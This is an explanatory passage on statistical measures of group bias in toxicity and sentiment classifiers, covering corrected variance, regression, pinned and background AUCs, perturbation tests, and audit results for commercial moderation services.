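Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of the spread between groups, including this distance, the average deviation from the mean and the variance. They found that all six overestimated the true spread, and they calculated the size of the overestimate for the variance.

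Let $Y_k$ be the observed mean score of term $k$, $\mu_k$ its true mean and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, for $K$ terms with independent errors. A bar marks an average over the terms. The observed variance is

$$
V = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(\sum_k Y_k^2 - K\bar Y^2\right).
$$

The expected square of an estimate is the square of its true value plus its squared standard error. So $E[Y_k^2] = \mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2$, and for the overall mean $E[\bar Y^2] = \bar\mu^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$. Substituting both gives

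$$
E[V] = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(\sum_k \mu_k^2 - K\bar\mu^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right) = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 .
$$

The observed variance is therefore too large by the average squared standard error. The correction subtracts that amount and replaces any negative result with zero. In the example with 20 terms, the excess is 0.02² = 0.0004, so an observed standard deviation of 0.025 between terms is corrected to $\sqrt{0.000625 - 0.0004} = 0.015$.

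When every term appears in the same templates, much of the error is shared across terms and does not affect the spread. The tester should subtract each template's average score across all terms before calculating the standard errors. Otherwise the correction removes too much and can hide real differences.

### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

A tester who wants a confidence interval for the spread might bootstrap the corrected variance. But each bootstrap sample comes from data that already contain sampling error, and resampling adds more. For a rate $\mu_k$ measured on $n_k$ cases, Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a bootstrap estimate is

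$$
\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k}\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right),
$$

which is nearly twice the original squared standard error. Their double-corrected estimator calculates this quantity for each group in each bootstrap sample and subtracts the average from the sample's variance.

They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups and about 5,000 people. In some simulations, the classifier was 80% accurate for every group, and in others its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. Groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

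| Accuracy across groups | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was 87.3% accurate, and they checked whether it correctly identified high earners equally often across five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up only 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested significant disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

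A variance is positive whenever the estimates differ at all, so its uncorrected bootstrap interval will almost always lie above zero, even for a classifier that treats every group alike. The corrected result does not prove that the classifier was fair, because the small groups provided too little evidence to tell.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting each gap as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or as zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 0.05 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.09 would count as 0.01. This prevents noise from inflating the total, but it understates real gaps, especially for small groups with wide intervals.

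### What to compare each group with

The same scores can lead to different reported results depending on what each group is compared with. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a set of harmless sentences an average score of 0.05 without an identity term, and adding different identity terms gives the averages below.

| Term | Mean score | Minus "White" | Minus the mean of the four terms | Minus the plain sentence |
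|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Asian | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hispanic | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Comparing every group with a single reference group is easy to explain and suits the question of whether a classifier treats disadvantaged groups worse than a privileged one. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), for example, compares every description of a patient with "White Male". This method leaves out the gaps between other groups, such as the 0.04 between "Black" and "Hispanic" in the table, unless the tester calculates them separately. Any chance error in the reference group's score also shifts every gap by the same amount. Wang, citing the sociologists Johfre and Freese, advises testers to name the reference group and not to choose men or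 white people by default.

Comparing each group with the overall mean avoids choosing a reference group, but the result depends on the list of terms. If the tester added five more terms for Black people, each scoring 0.20, the overall mean would rise from 0.14 to 0.173. The gap for "Hispanic" would change from 0.02 to −0.013, even though its scores stayed the same.

Comparing all pairs of terms includes every gap, but 20 terms make 190 pairs, and correcting for 190 tests makes each gap harder to detect. Averaging the differences can also hide a problem that affects only one group. If one of 20 terms scores 0.20 higher than the other 19, which all score the same, the average difference across all pairs is only 0.02. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison to fit the question and reporting the result for each group whenever possible.

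### One regression for all the groups

A regression can estimate all the gaps together. For the score $s_{jg}$ of template $j$ with a term for group $g$, the simplest version is

$$
s_{jg} = \alpha_j + \beta_g + \varepsilon_{jg}.
$$

The intercept $\alpha_j$ is the template's score for the reference group. The coefficient $\beta_g$ is the gap between group $g$ and the reference group, and $\varepsilon_{jg}$ is the residual. If we fit the model to the template averages from the eight-template example, with the male terms as the reference, we get a coefficient of 0.03 for the female terms and a standard error of 0.008, the same values as in the paired calculation.

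The regression becomes more useful when some templates lack some terms, or when the tester wants to include other variables, such as a name's frequency. The tester can estimate a separate intercept for each template (a fixed effect) or assume that the intercepts come from a shared normal distribution (a random effect). A model with random effects is called a mixed-effects model. Wang considers fixed effects easier to explain when the templates are a known set, and mixed-effects models attractive when there are many templates.

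Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used a mixed-effects model to study how strongly language models associate gendered words with personality traits. They included random intercepts for templates and trait words, and gave more weight to sentences that the language model scored as more natural. When they applied the same approach to two earlier studies of gender and occupations, they found gaps in the same direction as the original results and mostly similar in size. In one of those studies, gender explained only 6% of the variation in the association scores, so they described the bias as small.

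Giving each template its own intercept doesn't let the gap vary between templates. In the earlier example with 400 pairs from eight templates, a regression on all 800 scores with template intercepts would give a standard error of about 0.0008, a tenth of the correct value. The tester can avoid this underestimate by averaging within templates first, using clustered standard errors or adding a random slope, which lets each template have its own gap.

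### Separating race from age and frequency

In *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes*, Dayanik, Vu and Padó (2022) applied regression to the first names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The predictions of the 2018 competition entries were not public, so the researchers trained their own five systems to score the intensity of anger in a text. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a simple program whose only input was which words appeared in the text. The other four were neural networks, including one built on BERT.

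For each system, they fitted the model

$$
\text{score} \sim \text{race} + \text{gender} + \text{age} + \text{frequency}.
$$

The researchers coded age as whether the average American with the name was over or under 40. They estimated each name's frequency in text from a property of its representation in a language model. Before fitting, they checked whether the variables overlapped too much to separate their effects, using the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one variable's variation that the others predict. The highest value, which they considered acceptable, was 2.68 for frequency, so the other three variables predicted about 63% of the variation in frequency.

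| System | Race coefficient | Gender coefficient | Variation explained by all four variables | Race's share of the explained variation | Gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | −0.010* | 0.006 | 19% | 42% | 20% |
| Recurrent network | −0.010* | 0.002 | 17% | 47% | 2% |
| Attention network | −0.002 | 0.001 | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| BERT | −0.008 | −0.001 | 14% | 48% | 18% |
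| SVM | 0.001 | −0.003* | 60% | 3% | 86% |

An asterisk marks a coefficient significant at the 5% level. A negative race coefficient means lower anger scores for African American names, and a negative gender coefficient means lower scores for male names.

Dayanik and colleagues calculated each variable's share by adding the variables in every possible order and averaging how much that variable increased the explained variation. In the convolutional network, the variables together explain 19% of the variation. Race accounts for 42% of that, or about 8% of all the variation.

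They use explained variation to measure a system's overall bias, which makes the SVM look by far the worst. But its gender gap is only 0.003, less than a third of the convolutional network's race gap. The gap explains most of the variation in the SVM's scores because it is consistent and the scores vary very little between names. An operator would learn more from the coefficient, which gives the size of the gap.

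All four neural networks gave lower anger scores to African American names, but only two of the gaps were significant. Most of the anger systems tested in 2018 had given those names higher scores. Because the two analyses used different systems, the new one does not show that age or frequency caused the earlier result.

If a classifier handles rare names badly and Black names are rarer in its training data, people with those names are worse off even if adjusting for frequency shrinks the gap. Wang warns that controlling for a variable through which group membership affects the outcome can make a real disparity look smaller, and recommends reporting both the raw and the adjusted gap.

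Logistic regression is the equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. Dayanik and colleagues used it on six systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and included eight properties of the text, such as how far the pronoun was from the name. With these included, five of the systems were still significantly less accurate for women. For the oldest system, the odds of a correct answer were about 38% lower for a woman than for a man in a comparable text.

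### Combined identities

Combining identity terms, as in "Muslim woman", quickly multiplies the number of groups. Suppose "woman" raises a toxicity score by 0.03 and "Muslim" raises it by 0.04. If "Muslim woman" raises it by 0.07, that increase is larger than either separate one, but it is only their sum. If the combination had an additional effect of its own, called an interaction, the increase would differ from 0.07.

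Many audits report an intersectional bias whenever a combination of identities fares worse than each identity alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested this rule on simulated data with 738 combinations and no interactions between identities. The rule falsely flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset, compared with 0.09 for their alternative, which fits a regression with a coefficient for every identity and flags combinations that depart from the sum of their coefficients.

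They then asked 13 open language models to rate the personalities of 10,000 fictional Indian people. The common rule flagged 52 combinations per model and the regression method flagged 22, but only about nine were flagged by both. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation showed the strongest interactions in every model.

The regression method is less reliable when a model can give only a few possible answers. After Rahul and colleagues rounded the simulated answers to whole points on a questionnaire scale, the method produced at least one false flag in 20% of the datasets. Rounding can create an interaction. If two identities each raise a rating from 2.0 to 2.3, both ratings round to 2, but the combined rating of 2.6 rounds to 3.

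## Checking what the averages hide

A classifier can have a mean score gap of zero despite a large difference in errors, or a large gap despite making no errors. Other measures avoid one or both of these problems, but each fails to detect some other problems.

### Equal averages, unequal errors

Suppose a toxicity classifier scores every harmless comment about group A at 0.30. It scores 80% of the harmless comments about group B at 0.15 and the other 20% at 0.90. Both groups average 0.30, but their false positive rates differ at many thresholds.

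| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the operator wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless comments about group B and none of those about group A. At 0.2, the operator wrongly flags a larger share of the harmless comments about group A than of those about group B.

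The averages hide this because a group's mean score equals the share of its texts above the threshold, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. If $F_A(t)$ is the share of group A's texts that score above $t$, then

$$
\text{gap}(A,B) = \int_0^1 \bigl[F_A(t) - F_B(t)\bigr]\,dt .
$$

In the example, group A's share is 80 percentage points higher at thresholds between 0.15 and 0.30, and 20 points lower between 0.30 and 0.90. These differences cancel when averaged over all thresholds, since 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, but an operator uses only one threshold.

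Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, propose ignoring the sign of the difference at each threshold before adding the differences up. The result is the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 in the example. It is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of scores. They also trained a model on US census data with a penalty for any gap between the mean scores of men and women. The means became almost equal, but the distributions still differed.

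Something similar can happen with real comments. For *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 online comments, then trained it again with more weight on rare combinations of identity and toxicity. The average score of harmless comments that mention white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The same happened with comments about Muslims and gay people. A site that automatically removes everything above 0.9 would therefore delete more of these harmless comments, even though their average score had improved.

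The numbers are small. The percentages for white people are consistent with a rise from one comment to 19, out of about 180. Some labels are also debatable, since one of the "harmless" comments that scored 0.99 refers to "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville".

The simplest check is to plot each group's scores, and its false positive rate at every threshold, as *How AI Fails* (2025) does for two dialects. In that paper, harmless texts in African American English were flagged more often at every threshold. A difference that always has the same sign can't cancel out in the average.

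### When a perfect classifier has a gap

Even a perfect classifier has a gap in mean scores if one set of comments is more often toxic, as with the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" and "heterosexual". If 10% of the natural comments with one identity term are toxic and 20% of those with another, a classifier that scores toxic comments 1 and all others 0 has mean scores of 0.10 and 0.20.

A group's base rate is the share of texts about that group that belong to the class, and base rates vary widely. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of 1.8 million comments that human raters had labelled for toxicity. Overall, 8.0% were toxic, but the share was 13.7% for comments that mentioned women, 15.0% for men, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for homosexual people. On this data, a perfect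 classifier would score comments that mention homosexual people 0.20 higher, on average, than comments overall.

Forcing the gap to zero would create errors. If 10% of the comments with a term are toxic and the classifier flags 20% of them to match the rate for another term, at least 10 of every 90 harmless ones are false positives. Demographic parity is the rule that a classifier should select the same share of every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticise it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because it can rule out a perfect classifier. They propose equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A score meets this requirement at every threshold if harmless texts have the same distribution of scores in every group and toxic texts do too.

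A tester who compares mean scores on natural texts should calculate the gap separately for harmless and toxic texts. For a perfect classifier, both gaps are zero.

Even then, a difference in error rates can come from the texts instead of the classifier. Suppose 5% of calm comments and 60% of heated comments are toxic, whichever group they mention, and the classifier scores them 0.05 and 0.60. Heated comments make up 10% of those about group A and 30% of those about group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 4.5% for group A and 15.3% for group B, even though the classifier gives equally risky comments the same score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem infra-marginality and explains that it is hard to tell whether a difference in error rates comes from discrimination or from different distributions of risk. Using the same sentences for every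 group avoids the problem.

### Comparing error rates

Dixon and colleagues summarise the error rates for many identity terms with two sums. For a set of terms $T$,

$$
\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_{t\in T}\bigl|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t\bigr|,
$$

$$
\text{false negative equality difference} = \sum_{t\in T}\bigl|\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_t\bigr|.
$$

$\mathrm{FPR}$ and $\mathrm{FNR}$ are the false positive and false negative rates on the whole test set, and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ and $\mathrm{FNR}_t$ are the rates for sentences with term $t$. If three equally common terms have false positive rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the overall rate is 0.12, and the absolute differences from it add up to 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.36. A classifier with high error rates still scores zero if those rates are the same for every term.

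For their original classifier, Dixon and colleagues report summed differences of 74.13 for false positives and 36.73 for false negatives. With 51 terms, neither sum could exceed 51 for a single classifier, so the figures are probably totals across the ten copies they trained. That would make the average difference about 0.145 per term for false positives and 0.072 for false negatives. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that such sums grow with the number of terms, so results from different lists aren't comparable. Dividing by the number of terms solves this.

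Both sums also depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the classifier's false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. An operator who uses a different threshold needs to recalculate both sums.

When every group appears in the same templates, a tester can compare errors within each template. Wang and Song define a group's excess error as

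$$
\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Bigl(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{h\neq g} e_{th}\Bigr),
$$

where $T$ is now the set of templates, $G$ is the set of groups, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the classifier gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. They calculate it separately for hateful and harmless templates.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that a model classifies correctly. It was above 0.95 for all four language models tested in September 2026. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 Preview didn't flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. A test that used only harmless sentences would not have shown these differences.

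### Area under the curve and pinned AUC

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a classifier ranks texts, so it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a set $N$ of harmless texts and a set $P$ of toxic ones,

$$
\mathrm{AUC}(N,P) = \frac{1}{|N||P|}\sum_{x\in N}\sum_{y\in P}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x) < s(y)\bigr],
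$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and a tie counts as one half. If two harmless texts score 0.1 and 0.4 and two toxic ones score 0.3 and 0.8, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can miss a bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The classifier gives much higher scores to comments with "short", whether or not they are toxic. The AUC is still 0.93 for each word, because within each set most toxic comments score higher than most harmless ones. When they combine the three sets, the AUC falls to 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" now score higher than toxic comments with the other words. But you can't tell from the combined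 AUC which word is responsible.

Their solution was pinned AUC. For each term $t$, they mix a sample of the comments containing the term, $s(D_t)$, with an equally large sample of all comments, $s(D)$, and calculate the AUC of the mixture:

$$
\mathrm{pAUC}_t = \mathrm{AUC}\bigl(s(D_t) + s(D)\bigr), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|.
$$

"Short" has the lowest pinned AUC, at 0.79. The other two words each get 0.84. This is also below their separate AUC of 0.93, because the general sample they are mixed with contains comments with "short".

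### Why the same group abandoned it

A year later, the same group of Jigsaw researchers advised against pinned AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, show that it is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs. Let $D^-$ and $D^+$ be the harmless and toxic texts in the general sample, and $D_g^-$ and $D_g^+$ those about group $g$. Then

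$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{pAUC}_g ={}& w_1\,\mathrm{AUC}(D^-,D^+) + w_2\,\mathrm{AUC}(D_g^-,D_g^+) \\
&+ w_3\,\mathrm{AUC}(D^-,D_g^+) + w_4\,\mathrm{AUC}(D_g^-,D^+).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each weight is that kind's share of all harmless–toxic pairs. If half of the texts in each sample are toxic, every weight is 25%. Otherwise, the weights and the result change with the base rate.

They demonstrated this with the first version of Perspective and the 2018 template set. When they randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", the term's pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. This made the classifier look less biased, although it had not changed.

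The rise came from a change in the weights. After the deletion, two-thirds of the sentences with "gay" were toxic, so $w_4$ fell from 25% to about 17%. This is the weight on the comparison between harmless sentences with "gay" and toxic sentences in general, where the classifier did worst, with an AUC of only 0.57. Pinned AUC was reliable on the balanced templates its inventors used, but natural comments are rarely balanced in this way.

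### The measures that replaced it

In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues report the parts separately. They compare the texts about a group with all the other texts, which they call the "background".

| Measure | Harmless texts from | Toxic texts from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier separates toxic from harmless texts poorly within the group |
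| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the group | the background | Harmless texts about the group often score higher than toxic texts about others, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | the group | Toxic texts about the group often score lower than harmless texts about others, so false negatives are likely |

The proportion of toxic texts does not affect these measures, because each one compares a single set of harmless texts with a single set of toxic ones.

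Two further measures, the average equality gaps, compare texts of the same class. For toxic texts,

$$
\text{positive average equality gap} = \tfrac12 - \Pr\bigl[s(x) > s(y)\bigr],
$$

where $x$ is a random toxic text from the background and $y$ is a random toxic text about the group. The negative average equality gap does the same with harmless texts. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that texts about the group tend to score higher.

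Borkan and colleagues write that a value of zero means the two distributions have identical means, but this is not generally true. In the example at the start of this section, the means are identical, but a random harmless comment about group A scores higher than one about group B 80% of the time. With group A as the background, group B's negative average equality gap is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Group B has all the false positives at a threshold of 0.5, even though the minus sign seems to suggest that the classifier favours it. The BPSN AUC is more informative here. If toxic comments about both groups score 0.70, it is 1.0 for group A and 0.8 for group B.

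Borkan and colleagues compared the five measures on simulated scores, including these cases:

| Scores for the group, compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
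| Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Same means, more spread out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

In the last case, none of the measures indicates a problem. Some threshold still separates toxic from harmless texts perfectly, but an operator who uses a different one could make more errors on the group with the wider spread. The first two rows show a weakness of the equality gaps. They are close to their maximum even for a slight shift because they measure how consistently one group scores higher, not by how much.

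Borkan and colleagues then compared the first version of Perspective with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had added training data to reduce the bias. On the template set, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". But the negative equality gap for "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with "gay" scored higher than toxic sentences less often than before, but they still nearly always scored higher than other harmless sentences.

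Raters had marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of the real comments, including mentions in phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss. Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, usually towards scores that were too high. The bias was strongest for groups that people often attack online, including Black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for men, Christians and Asian people. The sixth version was clearly better on comments under 100 characters, which had been the focus of the extra training data. The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths.

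Researchers still use these measures. Surana's original classifier had an overall AUC of 0.940, but its BPSN AUC was 0.764 for comments about Black people and 0.780 for those about white people. After retraining, the BPSN AUC for white people rose to 0.884, even though more harmless comments about them scored above 0.9. The BPSN AUC counts how many pairs are in the wrong order, so it can improve while a few harmless comments get extremely high scores.

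Surana also checked whether the scores were calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the comments scoring about 0.8 are toxic. The average error was 0.010 for comments that mentioned no identity, 0.087 for those about white people and 0.144 for those about Jewish people. Some of this difference is probably noise, because only 83 comments were about Jewish people. They were spread over 15 score ranges, and random error in each range adds to the total. The bootstrap makes this worse, as it did for the variance between groups. The estimated gap for Black people, 0.085, is therefore near the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180.

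### Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

All the measures since the start of the section on error rates need correct labels. Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis, which Prabhakaran and colleagues used in their study of celebrity names, doesn't. The tester replaces a pronoun in each sentence $x$ with a series of names $n$ from a set $N$, giving new sentences $x_n$. Three numbers describe how the scores change:

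$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ScoreSens}(n) &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\bigl[s(x_n) - s(x)\bigr] \\
\text{ScoreDev} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\bigl[\text{standard deviation of } s(x_n) \text{ over } n\in N\bigr] \\
\text{ScoreRange} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\bigl[\max_{n} s(x_n) - \min_{n} s(x_n)\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

ScoreSens is the average change in score when one name replaces the original pronoun, so increases in some sentences can cancel out decreases in others. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much each sentence's score varies with the choice of name.

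In the earlier example of "I hate" followed by a singer's name, the scores have a range of 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. If "I hate him" had scored 0.75, it would contribute 0.15 to Justin Timberlake's ScoreSens and −0.06 to Rihanna's.

On 1,000 real comments from each of four sources, the toxicity classifier's ScoreDev was between 0.022 and 0.025. A sentiment classifier with scores from −1 to 1 had a ScoreDev between 0.070 and 0.083. Sentiment scores were more sensitive to names, even after allowing for the wider scale.

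A fourth measure, LabelDist, is the share of all flagged sentences that the classifier flags only before the swap or only after it, averaged over the names. It was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this as roughly 10% to 40% of toxic labels changing, but the measure counts changes in both directions. If the classifier flags 100 sentences before the swap, then drops 10 of them and adds 10 others, LabelDist is 20/110, or 18%.

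The method assumes that the name should not affect the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes wrong, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores.

The range of scores over several names should also be compared with the range over the same number of identical runs. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge fictional applicants and patients under six names, one for each combination of three racial or ethnic groups and two genders. In an early draft, they found that the range over the six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, and took this as evidence of substantial bias. But six scores tend to spread out more than two, so if the names had no effect and the noise were normally distributed, the expected ratio would still be 2.25.

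A range can also miss a small but consistent bias. In four of the hiring tests, the range was within the noise, but scores differed between names more consistently than chance would explain. Names typical of white men scored lowest, by a fraction of the normal variation between runs.

For yes-or-no decisions, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, use the counterfactual flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the decision changes:

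$$
\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(a_i) \neq \hat y(b_i)\bigr],
$$

where $\hat y$ is the decision. They asked 18 language models to assess call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts, for example on whether the worker had greeted the customer. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the decisions changed. These rates combine 13 kinds of change, including the worker's politeness and past performance scores as well as their name, so they are not a measure of demographic bias alone.

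### How 22 measures reduce to three types

Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures that compare how a system performs for different groups. They showed that 22 of these are versions of three general types. Each type combines a base measurement $\phi$, such as a mean score or a false positive rate, with a way $d$ of comparing its values, such as a difference or a ratio.

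| Type | General form for $k$ groups | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | average of $d(\phi_i, \phi_j)$ over all pairs of groups | How far apart are two groups? | Mean score gap |
| Background | sum or average of $d(\phi_{\text{background}}, \phi_i)$ over the groups | How far is each group from a common standard? | Equality differences, ScoreSens |
| Multi-group | $d(\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots, \phi_k)$ | Does the attribute matter at all? | ScoreDev, ScoreRange |

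The four exceptions include the BPSN and BNSP AUCs, which use different base measurements for the group and the background.

Czarnowska and colleagues then applied many of the measures to the same classifiers. The choice of base measurement made the most difference. For sentences that mentioned cis people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth, one sentiment classifier had an unusual false negative rate but an ordinary false positive rate. The false negative equality difference therefore showed a clear bias that the false positive version did not. Both results were correct, because the classifier treated the group differently only in positive sentences.

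Other disagreements came from how the groups were compared. Ratios can exaggerate small differences. If a classifier misses 0.1% of positive sentences with men's names and 0.3% of those with women's names, the ratio is 3 but the difference is 0.2 percentage points. Of the 15 measures that work with more than two groups, only the two average equality gaps can be positive or negative, so the other 13 can't show which group scores higher.

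### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mainly on how the operator will use the score and whether the test texts have correct labels. Counterfactual pairs do not need labels, as long as swapping the terms does not change the correct label.

| Use of the score | Texts with correct labels | Counterfactual pairs without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flag or reject at a fixed threshold | False positive and false negative rates for each group at that threshold | Flip rate at that threshold, with the number of changes in each direction |
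| Flag at a threshold that varies | Both error rates at every plausible threshold, plus the three AUCs | Area between the groups' score curves |
| Sort texts or rank candidates | Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC, plus the average equality gaps | Mean score gap and average change in rank |
| Read as a probability, or add to other scores | Calibration for each group, and a mean score gap for each class | Mean score gap |

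The tester should also consider which error does the harm. If a site deletes whatever its classifier flags, false positives silence people who have done nothing wrong, while false negatives leave the targets of abuse exposed. When the classifier selects for something desirable, such as suitability for a job, a false negative denies a qualified person an opportunity. Hardt and colleagues propose a weaker rule for such cases, equal opportunity, which only requires the classifier to accept the same share of qualified people from every group.

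Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure based on decisions and one based on scores. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, does this by calculating error rates and the AUC for each targeted group.

When natural texts have no labels, none of these measures can distinguish bias from a difference in base rates, so the tester has to label a sample. If the false positive rate is about 5%, 400 harmless texts per group are enough to estimate the difference between two groups to within about three percentage points.

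## What audits of moderation systems have found

Outside auditors can calculate most of the measures in the previous section by sending texts to a commercial moderation service and recording the scores, even though they usually can't see how the service works or what data its developers trained it on.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* tested five services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The researchers sent them more than five million queries, using texts from four public datasets. Civil Comments contains long online comments, and HateXplain contains shorter ones. SBIC focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen includes many machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, along with harmless sentences about the same groups.

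The table shows each service's false positive rate, followed by its false negative rate, in per cent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
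| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The paper also reports 70.3% accuracy, which on a dataset where half the texts are hateful would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. On Civil Comments, Google missed almost no hateful comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

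For individual groups, the audit reports pinned AUC. Jigsaw's researchers had abandoned this measure because it changes with the share of toxic texts, but the audit avoids that problem because half of each group's texts were hateful. Averaged over the five services, the pinned AUC on Civil Comments was lowest for comments about LGBTQIA+ people (0.73), Black people (0.74) and Muslims (0.74), and highest for comments about Latino people (0.83).

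Google's service produced the most extreme result, flagging 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people in ToxiGen. Half of the 400 are harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. The paper reports false positive rates of up to 99% for texts about Jewish and disabled people.

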